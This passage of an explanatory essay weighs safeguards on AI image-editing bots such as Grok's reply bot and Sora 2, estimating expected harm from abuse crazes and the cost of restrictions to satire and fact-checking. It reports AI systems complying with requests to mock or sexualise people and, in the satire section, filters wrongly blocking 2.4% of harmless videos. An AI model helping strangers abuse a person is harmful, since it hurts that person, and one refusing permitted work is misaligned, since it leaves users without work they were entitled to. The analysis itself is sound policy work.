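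But the same safeguards protect better in some deployments than in others. For the reply bot to do no more harm than the private chat, its compliance rate would have to be about 0.56%, one-ninth of the chat's. The developer can't know whether the bot meets that rate without testing whole threads.

Safeguards also enforce only the rules a company has written. Most filters would not recognise anything in the pregnancy video as sexual, and most platforms would allow a pig's snout. A model can follow its rules and still help 200 strangers mock a woman under her own photo.

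### Can anyone forecast a craze?

Nobody can reliably predict which feature will set off a wave of abuse, or when. The research on thresholds and song downloads suggests that luck can play a large part. This is a good reason to distrust any single forecast, but assessment can still be useful.

An assessor can use a range of harm estimates. Suppose there is a 95% chance that shame keeps the reply bot's expected harm at 450, and a 5% chance that a craze raises it to 18,000. The average is about 1,330. Roughly two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely craze, so a company that plans only for the most likely outcome would ignore most of the expected harm.

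Weidinger and colleagues suggest using comparable technologies to get a first idea of systemic effects. X had an unusually good comparison in the undressing requests of May 2025, though it could not have predicted from them how large the later wave would be.

Limits on each photo, checks before publication and a rule for pausing the bot reduce the damage if a craze begins and add little burden otherwise, so adopting them doesn't require a precise forecast. The 5% above is invented, and reasonable people could put it at 1% or 20%. Even at 1%, the craze would account for more than a quarter of the expected harm.

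### The cost to satire and fact-checking

Restrictions also stop legitimate uses. About a week after Sora's launch, users complained that they could hardly make anything without an error message, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. In OpenAI's tests for sexual content with a real person's likeness, its systems had wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless videos. Those tests may have missed many ordinary requests, or OpenAI may have tightened its rules after launch. Many of the blocked requests may also have involved copyrighted characters, which are a separate problem.

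A platform can avoid most of the harm that safeguards would do to fact-checking. People ask for fact-checks in text and usually get text back, and images are only a small part of Grok's traffic. A platform could require permission for edits of people's photos and leave nearly all other conversations alone. It should not delay text answers, because much of their value comes from appearing before a false claim spreads. Some text replies also insult or defame people, but the platform can check those for abuse while still letting readers question a claim.

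Satire is harder to protect because its purpose is often to ridicule someone. A permission rule without exceptions would let a president block every unflattering edit of an official photo. The platform could let users edit pictures of politicians and other powerful people without permission, while still refusing to sexualise them. This exception would need care because politicians are also targets of sexualised abuse, making up 5.3% of the targets in the NSII that Fontana and colleagues identified, and because the platform would sometimes misjudge who counts as powerful.

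Some good jokes would still be lost. If a resident wants to mock a little-known local official, the bot might treat the official as a private person and refuse to edit the photo. If the private chat allows non-sexual caricatures, the resident could make one there and post it under their own name. The extra minute or two seems worth it to stop strangers from using the bot to mock anyone who posts a selfie.
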